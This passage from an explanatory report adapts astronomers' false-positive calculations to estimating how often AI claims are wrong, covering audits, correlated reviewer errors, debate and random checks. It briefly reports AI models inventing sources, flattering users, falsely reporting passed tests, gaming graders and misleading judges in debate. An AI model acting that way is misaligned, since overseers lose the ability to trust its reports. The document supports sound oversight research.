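Artificial signals can fill part of this gap, because astronomers can make them as small and faint as they like. Díaz and colleagues tested PASTIS this way, and RAVEN's developers tested their program on a larger scale. Such tests show whether a program recognises the kinds of false positives its developers thought of, but not how often each kind occurs or whether there are others.

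A fairer test would compare FPPs recorded in advance with later measurements. This is sometimes possible, since other teams confirmed 14 of the 103 candidates in *Identification of the Top TESS Objects of Interest for Atmospheric Characterization* while its analysis was still under way. To measure an error rate this way, observers would have to report failures as well as confirmations, and choose some validated planets at random rather than because they looked interesting or suspicious. Even then, many of the smallest planets around faint stars could not be confirmed or ruled out until better instruments were available.

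## Calculating an error probability for an AI claim

An overseer can estimate the error probability of an AI claim in much the same way as astronomers calculate a false positive probability (FPP). The main difference is where the prior comes from. Astronomers can use surveys of planets and stars, but no comparable survey of AI errors exists. The overseer starts instead from an audited sample, a set of similar claims that people have checked at full cost. The procedure has six steps:

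1. State the claim so that it is either true or false.
2. List the ways in which it could be wrong.
3. Take a prior from an audited sample of similar claims.
4. Estimate how often wrong claims would show the same evidence as this one, compared with true claims.
5. Compare the resulting error probability with a threshold that suits the use.
6. Record the inputs and the events that would reopen the case.

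### Stating the claim

Small changes in wording can change an error probability a great deal. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a week in December 2025 when they ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on 700 problems from the work of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these, and the error rate depends on which claim one makes about them:

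| Claim about an answer | True for | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is valid for some reading of the problem | 63 of 200 | 68.5% |
| It answers the question Erdős intended | 13 of 200 | 93.5% |
| It is also the first known solution to all or part of the problem | 5 of 200 | 97.5% |

These rates are out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate. Such a certificate removes the first sort of error but not the second, because Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one people care about.

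*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) deals with this by listing the exact statement behind each AI result and the limit of what its source claims. The entry for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, restricts the result to fluids acted on by an external force. Someone who remembered only that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes" might wrongly apply the result to fluids without one.

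Claims from data analysis need the same care. "This gene variant raises cholesterol" is a claim about causes, and it leaves open whose cholesterol and by how much. A narrower claim is that, in version 3 of this health survey, carriers of the variant have higher average cholesterol than non-carriers of the same age and sex. Someone with the data could check this.

### Seven kinds of error

The list of errors serves the same purpose as the astronomers' list of eclipsing binaries. Some of the errors have measured rates from 2025 and 2026.

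| Error | Example | Measured rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in reasoning | A proof uses a theorem outside the conditions where it holds | Yes, mostly in mathematics |
| Invented source | A reference points to a paper that nobody wrote | Yes, in several large counts |
| Faulty data or tool | A program fails and the analysis treats missing values as zeros | Only for failures along the way |
| Answer to a different question | A correct proof solves an easier problem than the intended one | Yes, in a few small audits |
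| Answer shaped to please the grader | A report agrees with a user who is mistaken | Only in artificial tests |
| Deliberate falsehood | A model reports that a test passed although its own notes record a failure | No established rate for ordinary work |
| Unknown | An error that nobody has thought of | No |

The figures for reasoning errors come from questions chosen for their difficulty, so they would be too high for routine work. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof questions, the question writers also classified the errors in the answers. Logical errors were the most common. They appeared in 42% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which was particularly prone to them, while every other kind of error stayed below 20%.

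Invented sources are the easiest errors to count because a computer can check whether a source exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% of the web links these systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so the pages probably never existed. In a second test, three models used a link checker to correct their citations, and each model's share of broken links fell below 1%.

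Some invented references also reach print. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and Barbre, 2026) found 17 in the 2026 proceedings of one computing-education conference, up from 3 the year before. The 17 appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), such references are spread over many papers, with only a few in each.

A claim with an invented source may still be true, and a working link may lead to a page that does not support the claim. Rates of invented sources and unsupportive pages measure how often support is missing, so an overseer cannot simply add them to rates of false claims.

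The probability of an error from faulty data or tools is harder to estimate, because most counts cover errors made during the work rather than errors in the result. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) found 688 error events in the logs of AI research agents. Most of Claude's errors were misuses of tools, while GPT-5.4 made fewer errors, mainly in reasoning. Only one of the 688 was a fabrication. But the paper identified reasoning errors by searching for phrases such as "let me correct", so it missed errors that the agents didn't notice, and many of the reasoning errors it found may never have affected a conclusion.

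In the Erdős test, 50 of the 63 valid answers addressed a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. A milder form of the same error is a conclusion broader than the experiment behind it. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that writes research papers, reports a manual check of five AI-written papers. In two of them, the checkers found no mistakes in 260 numbers but three mistakes in 86 sentences that made claims. The typical surviving error was a result stated for more methods or settings than the study had tested.

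Much less evidence is available for estimating how often a claim is false because the answer was shaped to please the grader. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, persisted at a rate of 78.5% after attempts to correct it. This rate does not measure the share of claims that are false because of sycophancy. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) shows how easily a scoring rule can fail to discourage false claims. Its AI agents explored virtual worlds with invented laws of nature, and the score counted correct laws without subtracting anything for false ones. An agent that found three laws and made up two more could score as well as one that reported only the three. If a system has trained against its grader, the grader's past record may no longer apply.

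Experimenters can put a model under pressure and count how often it lies, but that count does not give the rate of deliberate falsehoods in ordinary reports. Leaving this row at zero because nobody has measured that rate would repeat the mistake made with Kepler-452b, where the odds of 424 to 1 left out instrument noise.

### A prior from checked claims

Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing a report, has been through a useful audit. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce them or look for support in the literature. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

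| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 14.5% |
| Findings from the literature | 28 | 23 | 17.9% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 42.1% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 20.6% |

If Kosmos had made the cholesterol claim, 14.5% would be a better prior error rate than 20.6%, because the claim is a data analysis. "The variant probably acts through the liver" would be an interpretation, with a prior error rate about three times as high as the rate for data analyses. None of these rates is precise, because the groups are small and Kosmos's developer ran the study and chose the reports.

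A list of successes cannot supply a prior. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) looks at a public register of work on Erdős problems and counts about 60 entries in which AI worked alone. People add results to the register as they learn of them, so it does not show how many other attempts failed.

An overseer also needs to know which checks the claims had passed before anyone audited them. The 68.5% error rate in the Erdős test applies to answers that Aletheia's own checker had approved. Using that rate as the prior and then treating the checker's approval as new evidence would count the approval twice.

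Some audits cannot establish whether a claim is right. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared claims from four AI research systems with the sources, code and experiments behind them. Of the 362 comparisons for their own system, XCIENTIST, 3 showed a mismatch and 26 could not be settled from the records. Of the 344 for the other three systems together, 14 showed a mismatch and 172 could not be settled.

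The mismatch rate for those three systems could therefore be anywhere between 4% and 54%. Leaving out the unsettled cases gives 8%, but that assumes mismatches are no more common among them than among the settled cases. Poor records may well go with poor work, so the prior should be a range. Wang and colleagues say that most of XCIENTIST's advantage came from having fewer unverifiable records, which makes their audit better evidence about record-keeping than about truth.

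### How often wrong claims look right

For the fourth step, the overseer needs to know how often true claims would show the evidence in question and how often false claims would. If the evidence is a reviewer's approval, the overseer can measure both rates by giving the reviewer claims already known to be true or false.

Audits often find too few false claims to calculate an error probability, but researchers can create more. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from each of several AI-written reports and tested whether an automated auditor could identify the ones that had been corrupted. Another of its experiments gave eight machine-learning researchers an AI-written paper with 36 planted errors, and some of them could also question AI auditors. RAVEN's developers similarly added artificial eclipses to real TESS light curves. These tests cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant,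 and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

ScientistCrew's automated auditor shows why the kind of error matters. It compared each sentence of a paper with a recorded list of the paper's claims, so a sentence that made too broad a claim passed if the list contained the same claim. Measuring how often the auditor caught wrong numbers would not have revealed this problem.

The consistency of a model's answers can also serve as evidence. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a news source is careful, and gives the source's report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if not. The chance that the report is true should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. If the model gives 85% when asked directly, we can tell that at least one of its numbers is wrong without knowing whether the report is true.

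*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tried this on seven current models, using questions whose correct probabilities were known. Within every model, the more inconsistent answers tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A large inconsistency is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but a small one is weaker evidence in its favour, because perfectly consistent numbers can still rest on a wrong assumption.

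### Worked example: one reviewer

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of claims similar to the cholesterol claim are wrong, and that one reviewer passes every true claim and 20% of false ones. Suppose also that the reviewer passes the cholesterol claim.

- Before the review, the odds of wrong to right are 1 : 9.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2.
- After the review, the odds are 0.2 : 9, so the error probability is 0.2 / 9.2 = 2.2%.

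Counting 1,000 claims gives the same result. The reviewer passes all 900 true claims and 20 of the 100 false ones, so 20 of the 920 passed claims, or 2.2%, are false. That share would rise to 2.4% if the reviewer passed only 90% of the true claims, and to 4.3% if the reviewer passed all the true claims and 40% of the false ones. Measuring how many false claims get through is therefore more important than measuring how many true claims the reviewer wrongly rejects.

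Breaking the errors down by kind shows what to check next. Suppose the 100 false claims looked like this:

| Reason the claim is wrong | False claims | Passed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in reasoning | 40 | 4 |
| Invented source | 10 | 0 |
| Faulty data or tool | 20 | 6 |
| Answer to a different question | 25 | 7 |
| Answer shaped to please the grader | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Slips in reasoning are the most common error before the review, but only four remain among the claims that pass. Even a perfect second check of the reasoning would lower the error probability only to 1.7%. Checking whether the analysis answers the question posed could remove seven errors and lower the probability to 1.4%, and may take ten minutes.

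The table has no row for unknown errors. Suppose that 10 of the 900 claims the auditors counted as true are false in a way that neither the auditors nor the reviewer noticed. Then 30 of the 920 claims that pass are wrong, or 3.3%. If further checks removed all 20 listed errors, 10 of the remaining 900 claims would still be wrong, so the error probability could not fall below 1.1%.

### Two uses of the same claim

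The formula sets the threshold at W / (W + E), where W is the loss from waiting and E is the loss from an error.

A laboratory might use the cholesterol claim to choose a gene for a small experiment on cells. Having a person redo the analysis first would delay the experiment by a week, so W = 1. If the claim is false, skipping that check would waste nine weeks of work, so E = 9. The threshold is 1/10, or 10%. The claim's error probability is 2.2%, which is below the threshold, so the laboratory should skip the check and go ahead.

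A company might use the same claim to start developing a drug. Redoing the analysis would still delay the work by one week, but a false claim would waste 199 weeks of work. The threshold for accepting the claim is therefore an error probability of 1/200, or 0.5%. At 2.2%, accepting it would lose about 4.3 weeks on average, while waiting would lose just under one, so the company should have the analysis redone. Other evidence could replace the new analysis only if it were at least 4.4 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A second reviewer could provide evidence that strong only by catching errors the first one misses.

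If the error probability is a range, the threshold may fall inside it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests a rule for safety filters that have only a range for the probability of harm. The upper end of the range determines whether the system deploys its output, abstains, or defers the decision. In the example, the range from 2.2% to 3.3% makes no difference to either use, but with a threshold of 3% it would be a reason to wait until someone had narrowed it.

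### What to record, and when to reopen the case

A bare figure of 2.2% is of little use a year later. The overseer should record:

- the exact claim, its date, and the version of the AI system that made it
- the data, code and sources behind it
- the errors considered, including any that nobody could put a rate on
- the audited sample, how people chose it, and what its claims had already passed
- the reviewer's pass rates for true and false claims, and how anyone measured them
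- the intended use, the threshold, and the person who accepted the claim.

Liu and colleagues propose a similar record, called a Knowledge Object, which contains a claim with its evidence, its limits and the names of the people who validated it. Later users can then see what somebody has already checked. Wang and colleagues add that the record must reflect changes in the work. In one of their examples, an AI system proposed an addition to an existing model but then built and tested a replacement for that model. If the report attributes the result to the addition, its claim may be false even though the number is correct.

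A case should be reopened automatically if the data change, a journal retracts a source, or a new audit shows that the reviewer misses more errors than people thought. A new use of the claim should also reopen the case, because the threshold will be different. When an overseer discovers a kind of error that was not on the list, every claim accepted with that list should be reassessed, just as better distances from Gaia affected many Kepler planets at once.

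Claims that something does not exist should be dated. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that no prior literature was found for an AI proof "as of the date of this writing", which allows for an earlier solution to be found later. Such solutions are often found. Feng and colleagues mention three Erdős problems for which an AI solution was announced as new but later proved redundant, and their own count of new solutions fell from nine to five as they searched further.

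### The case for calculating

Anyone who acts on an AI claim risks being wrong, whether or not they calculate that risk. Writing the calculation down lets other people see which assumption matters most and replace it if they disagree. It also shows which check would be most worthwhile, as the table of errors did for the cholesterol claim. Two research projects suggest that AI systems could do much of this calculation.

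In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would answer questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use them to make predictions. Each theory's weight would be proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood, as in the validation formula. Simpler theories would get higher priors, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down would halve its prior. A theory ten bits longer than its rival would therefore start with about a thousandth of its rival's prior.

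The system would then average over the theories instead of choosing the best one. If two theories fit the evidence equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the average still includes the possible harm. Bengio and colleagues want to use this as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. The system would also not be limited to theories that people had listed in advance, which might help with missing explanations.

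The design treats what people say as evidence, not as fact. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most of the training text into statements such as "this author claimed x on this date", so that the system has to infer whether x is true. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way. This is relevant to answers that please the grader and deliberate falsehoods, the two rows of the error table with the least data.

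Scientist AI does not supply the missing error rates. Bengio and colleagues have specified what the conversion of the text must achieve, but they have not given an algorithm for it. By "honest" they mean that the system reports its best estimate, which can still be wrong if the data or the priors are poor. LawZero, which is developing the system, says that the proof does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. An overseer would still have to compare the system's probabilities with what turned out to be true.

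Current models already have some of the consistency that Scientist AI is meant to learn. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave direct answers that were, on average, within two percentage points of the values implied by their other answers. Three other models had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

POPPER, the other project, already attaches a controlled error rate to hypotheses, including ones that AI has generated. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built it from AI agents that test a hypothesis by looking for its consequences in large datasets. Each test starts from the assumption that the hypothesis is false and produces a p-value. POPPER converts this into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect:

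e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. For α = 10%, the product must reach 10. If the hypothesis is false, the product averages at most 1, so it reaches 10 in at most a tenth of cases, even if the agents decide after each test whether to continue.

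One example concerned whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune protein interleukin-2. The published numbers fit κ = 0.5. The first test found nothing (p = 1) and gave an e-value of 0.5. The second had p = 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.3, which raised the product of the e-values to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, but the later total implies that it counted as another 0.5. The fourth had p = 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.8, well above 10.

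Huang and colleagues measured false acceptances by shuffling the columns of their datasets to destroy any real relationships, much as the Kepler team scrambled light curves. With α set at 10%, POPPER accepted 8.2% to 10.3% of the hypotheses that the shuffling had made false, depending on the dataset, and 58% to 64% of the hypotheses counted as true. The error guarantee requires each test to check a real consequence of the hypothesis, and removing the agent that verifies this raised false acceptances on one dataset to 34%. False acceptances reached 78% with a weaker language model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Misread p-values were the most common cause of the failures that the team analysed, at 36%, while hallucination accounted for less than 1%.

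Like a p-value, POPPER's 10% is not the chance that an accepted hypothesis is false, which also depends on the prior. Using the rates for the dataset with 10.3% false acceptances, where POPPER accepted 63.8% of true hypotheses:

| Share of proposed hypotheses that are true | Accepted hypotheses that are false |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 59% |

POPPER provides the likelihood ratio for step four, which is about 6 in favour of a hypothesis it accepts. The overseer still needs an audited sample to estimate the prior odds.

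### Stars can be counted, but can AI errors?

Astronomers can count binary stars, and the laws of gravity and optics determine what their eclipses look like. But there is no settled list of AI errors, and their kinds and frequencies change with each new model and even with the instructions. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an experiment in which telling an AI analyst in capital letters to support a hypothesis led it to search aggressively for significant results. An error rate measured under neutral instructions would not apply to that analyst.

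Hullman also warns against turning agreement into probability. If 90 of 100 ways of analysing a dataset give the same answer, that does not mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right, because the 100 analyses are not a random sample from a well-defined population. The same is true of 90 favourable answers out of 100 from an AI reviewer. She wants developers to state what the signal from each automated check is supposed to show and on what assumptions, not to abandon such checks.

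The prior does not need a complete catalogue of error types. If people check a random sample of claims thoroughly enough to find the false ones, their count includes errors of every kind, even kinds nobody has named. The Kosmos audit worked this way, since the scientists tried to reproduce each statement rather than look for particular mistakes. A catalogue matters more in step four, because a reviewer who catches nearly all reasoning errors may miss nearly all cases where the AI answered the wrong question.

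Astronomers did not have a complete catalogue either. They validated Kepler-9d before anyone knew how common small planets were, and they learned how often Kepler's noise could imitate a planet only by searching altered data. Unlike the frequency of binary stars, however, an AI system's error rates can change when the system, the instructions or the type of task changes, so an overseer should repeat the audit each time.

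*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) raises a different objection, that even a reliable error rate would be useless in mathematics. It describes an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, of which 99 are completely correct. Since nobody knows which one is wrong, a mathematician cannot build on any of them without checking it. This objection is strong when results form long chains. If a theorem depends on 50 such papers and their errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong, so formal proof is the right solution there. But a 1% error rate is still good enough for choosing which paper to read first or which conjecture to test on a computer.

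The objection about counting is hardest to answer for claims unlike any that people have been able to check. If a model reports that the successor it helped to train has no concealed aims, there may be no audited sample of similar reports, and the procedure stops at step three. An overseer can still calculate how low the prior probability of error would have to be for the claim to pass. With the reviewer from the worked example and a threshold of 0.5%, the claim passes only if no more than about 2.5% of similar claims are wrong. If nobody can show that the rate is that low, the overseer has no grounds for accepting the claim at that threshold.

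## What can stand in for a direct check

The company in the worked example could accept the cholesterol claim only if the probability that it was false was below 0.5%, and after one reviewer's approval that probability was still 2.2%. If nobody can redo the analysis, the company needs other evidence. It could add reviewers, compare a model's answers to related questions, have two models argue about the claim, or test randomly chosen details. The value of each method depends mainly on how often it would pass a false claim.

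### Three reviewers instead of one

Suppose the company adds two reviewers who, like the first, pass every true claim and 20% of false ones. If the three reviewers' mistakes are independent, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of false claims get past all three. Among 1,000 claims, 100 are false, so on average 0.8 false claims get through along with the 900 true ones. The error probability is 0.8 / 900.8, or about 0.09%.

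Now suppose that 10 of the 100 false claims pass every reviewer, perhaps because the reviewers all learned the same mistaken fact. The reviewers judge the other 90 independently, as before. The 10 get through however many reviewers look at them, along with 90 × 0.008 = 0.72 of the others. The error probability is 10.72 / 910.72, or 1.2%.

| Reviewers who all approve | Independent mistakes | A tenth of false claims pass everyone |
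|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.1% |
| Any number | Approaches zero | Never below 1.1% |

A kind of error that all available reviewers miss for the same reason is a shared blind spot. An extra reviewer removes four fifths of the false claims outside the blind spot and none of those inside it, so the error probability has a floor:

floor = πs / (1 − π + πs)

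Here π is the share of claims that are wrong before review, and s is the share of those wrong claims that pass every reviewer. With both at 10%, the floor is 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. To bring the floor below 0.5%, the company would have to cut s to about 4.5% with a check that catches some of the blind-spot errors, or cut π to about 4.8% with a more reliable AI system.

To find the floor, the company has to give every reviewer the same false claims and count how many all three pass. Testing each reviewer separately would show only that each passes 28% of false claims. Someone who assumed independence would then calculate that all three pass 0.28³ = 2.2% of them and get an error probability of 0.24%, about a fifth of the real one.

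### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

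Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of that trend, since two good models that both give the right answer would be marked wrong when the key is wrong. Tempting wrong options probably matter too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

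Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

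Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and no panel with that correlation could exceed 2.6, however many judges it had. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so this error rate should be lower for claims with a clear answer.

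The average correlation does not determine the size of a blind spot. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two pools of models can have identical correlations between every pair and still differ in how often all the models are wrong at once. Chen therefore counted such cases directly. A pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed together on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. Chen's explanation is a formula with the same structure as the reviewer example:

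share that all m models get wrong = s + (1 − s)aᵐ

Here s is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, and a is each model's error rate on the remaining questions. As m grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only s.

Question format also mattered. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model missed. When 79 of these questions were asked again without the answer options, all the models missed the same 10 (12.7%). A multiple-choice test of reviewers could therefore hide a large shared blind spot. However, models that all miss an open question may give different wrong answers, and an overseer who compared the answers would notice the disagreement. So Chen's rates are upper limits on how often the whole pool would endorse the same false answer.

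Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a situation closer to the company's, in which two models judge whether the same claim is true. If the first passes a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

share of false claims that both pass = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two reviewers who each pass 20%, the first term is 4%. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for the written answers of 15 models, the second term adds another 4%. The company's error probability would then be 0.9%, twice the figure for independent reviewers.

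Choosing models from different families helped little. When the team read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Reading activations instead of written answers cut shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, almost entirely because the readings were more accurate, and the readings still failed together at least as often as their accuracy alone would predict.

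Errors in forecasts may overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. This comparison is rough because the models and the people answered different questions. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

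Asking one model the same question repeatedly is the easiest way to test for agreement, but that agreement can be almost no evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, on difficult science questions. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets and 52% of all sets, so agreement barely changed the odds. These figures imply that a rule requiring 80% agreement would have accepted about 71% of the wrong majority answers and 83% of the right ones.

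### Why a spectrum and an image work so well together

Astronomers can combine checks that together lower the false positive probability (FPP) more than independent checks would. For Kepler-19b, a spectrum and an image together lowered it to 0.05%, while independent checks with the same separate effects would have lowered it only to about 0.5%.

The image and the spectrum fail for different physical reasons. An image misses a companion too close to the target, while a spectrum provides little information about a faint binary in the background. A second image from a similar telescope would have missed the same close companions.

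The company can lower its floor in the same way. Suppose it adds a check that catches 80% of the blind-spot errors and no others. Two of those ten errors remain, along with the 0.72 others that pass three reviewers, so the error probability falls to 2.72 / 902.72, or 0.3%, which is lower than any number of extra reviewers could bring it. For the cholesterol claim, such a check might repeat the comparison in a different health survey, which would not share the first survey's faulty records.

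Different kinds of check can still miss the same error. For example, an image and a spectrum can both miss an eclipsing pair of stars in a wide orbit around the target star.

### Comparing answers to related questions

Potash tested for contradictions among one model's probabilities. Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to errors that two models share. They gave both models a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". Only one can be true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake, which can be detected without knowing which statement is true.

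Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of the 10, they also accept the true statement, so comparing their verdicts on the two statements exposes the error. In the other four, they reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and look the same as when both models are right. The team proved that no analysis of the verdicts alone can distinguish these two situations without further assumptions.

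After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, and the rest would have gone undetected. The comparison misses an even larger share when a model has learned to answer such pairs consistently, because nearly all of its remaining errors will produce no contradiction.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. A debater can point to a specific flaw in the other side's case, so debate might expose errors that a reviewer working alone would miss. But the theory assumes that one debater argues honestly for the right answer. If both debaters are copies of a model that holds a false belief, the one defending the right answer may do it badly.

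*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges in all. Judges first chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology, then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, an arrangement called consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference chance could easily explain.

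Debate improved the judges' answers, but they still chose the false statement 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best arrangement, a weighted vote among several judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be chance. When similar judges discussed their verdicts, those in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong, so discussion among similar reviewers can turn a useful disagreement into a shared error.

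Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simpler form of debate in which one model proposes an answer, another says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles with known solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points in three of five combinations of models. Lowering that rate from 20% to 10% in the worked example would reduce the error probability from 2.2% to 1.1%.

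In the other two combinations, the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it. These two problems may explain the result, though five combinations are too few to be sure. An overseer can test for both before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues also found that later rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so one written criticism may be enough.

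A debate can also reach the right verdict but mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many sets of true arguments can win the same debate. A debater who correctly argues that a drug is safe could choose true arguments that make a rival company look careless. The judge would then be right about the drug but would also form an untested opinion of the rival.

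Holland and colleagues demonstrate this in a mathematical model of debate. In each round, one debater estimates a probability and the other can challenge it. The judge rejects an estimate only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance, so the debater can shift every estimate slightly and still win. The pattern of shifts carries information about an unrelated question, and the amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking whether the estimates lean the same way over many rounds limits this effect but doesn't remove it. The model has no human judges and measures information rather than changes in belief, so it shows that a debater has an opportunity to mislead, but not how well this would work. An error probability based on a debate covers only the claim under debate.

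### Questioning with random checks

People can only measure how often agreement and debate pass false claims, and the rate may be different for the next claim. A random check can come with a mathematical limit on that rate which holds for every false claim. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts it to a person questioning a language model and allows for the person's own mistakes.

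Their main example is a conference schedule that a model has drawn up and says is free of conflicts. The organiser proceeds as follows:

1. Before the conversation, write down every requirement the schedule must meet, for instance that no speaker is in two rooms at once. Choose δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and a maximum number of rounds.
2. Draw one requirement at random and ask the model for the records that show it holds.
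3. Compare the answer with the original records. If the check fails, reject the claim.
4. If it passes, multiply an evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/q.
5. Accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ. If the rounds run out first, reject it.

The number q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes one round. A schedule with a conflict breaks at least one of the J requirements, so the organiser draws a broken one with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability c, then q = 1 − c/J.

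Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model says and however it adapts to earlier questions. If a claim is true and there are enough rounds for the score to reach 1/δ, the chance of accepting it is at least the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly. The organiser can ask other questions, but they don't count towards the score.

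The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that random checks are useful only when a false claim is likely to fail each one. With 100 requirements, a 90% chance of checking correctly and δ = 5%, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks. Going through the whole list once would take 100 checks and would catch a single conflict 90% of the time. Worse, a true claim must pass all 300 checks, and at 90% per check its guaranteed chance of doing so is practically zero.

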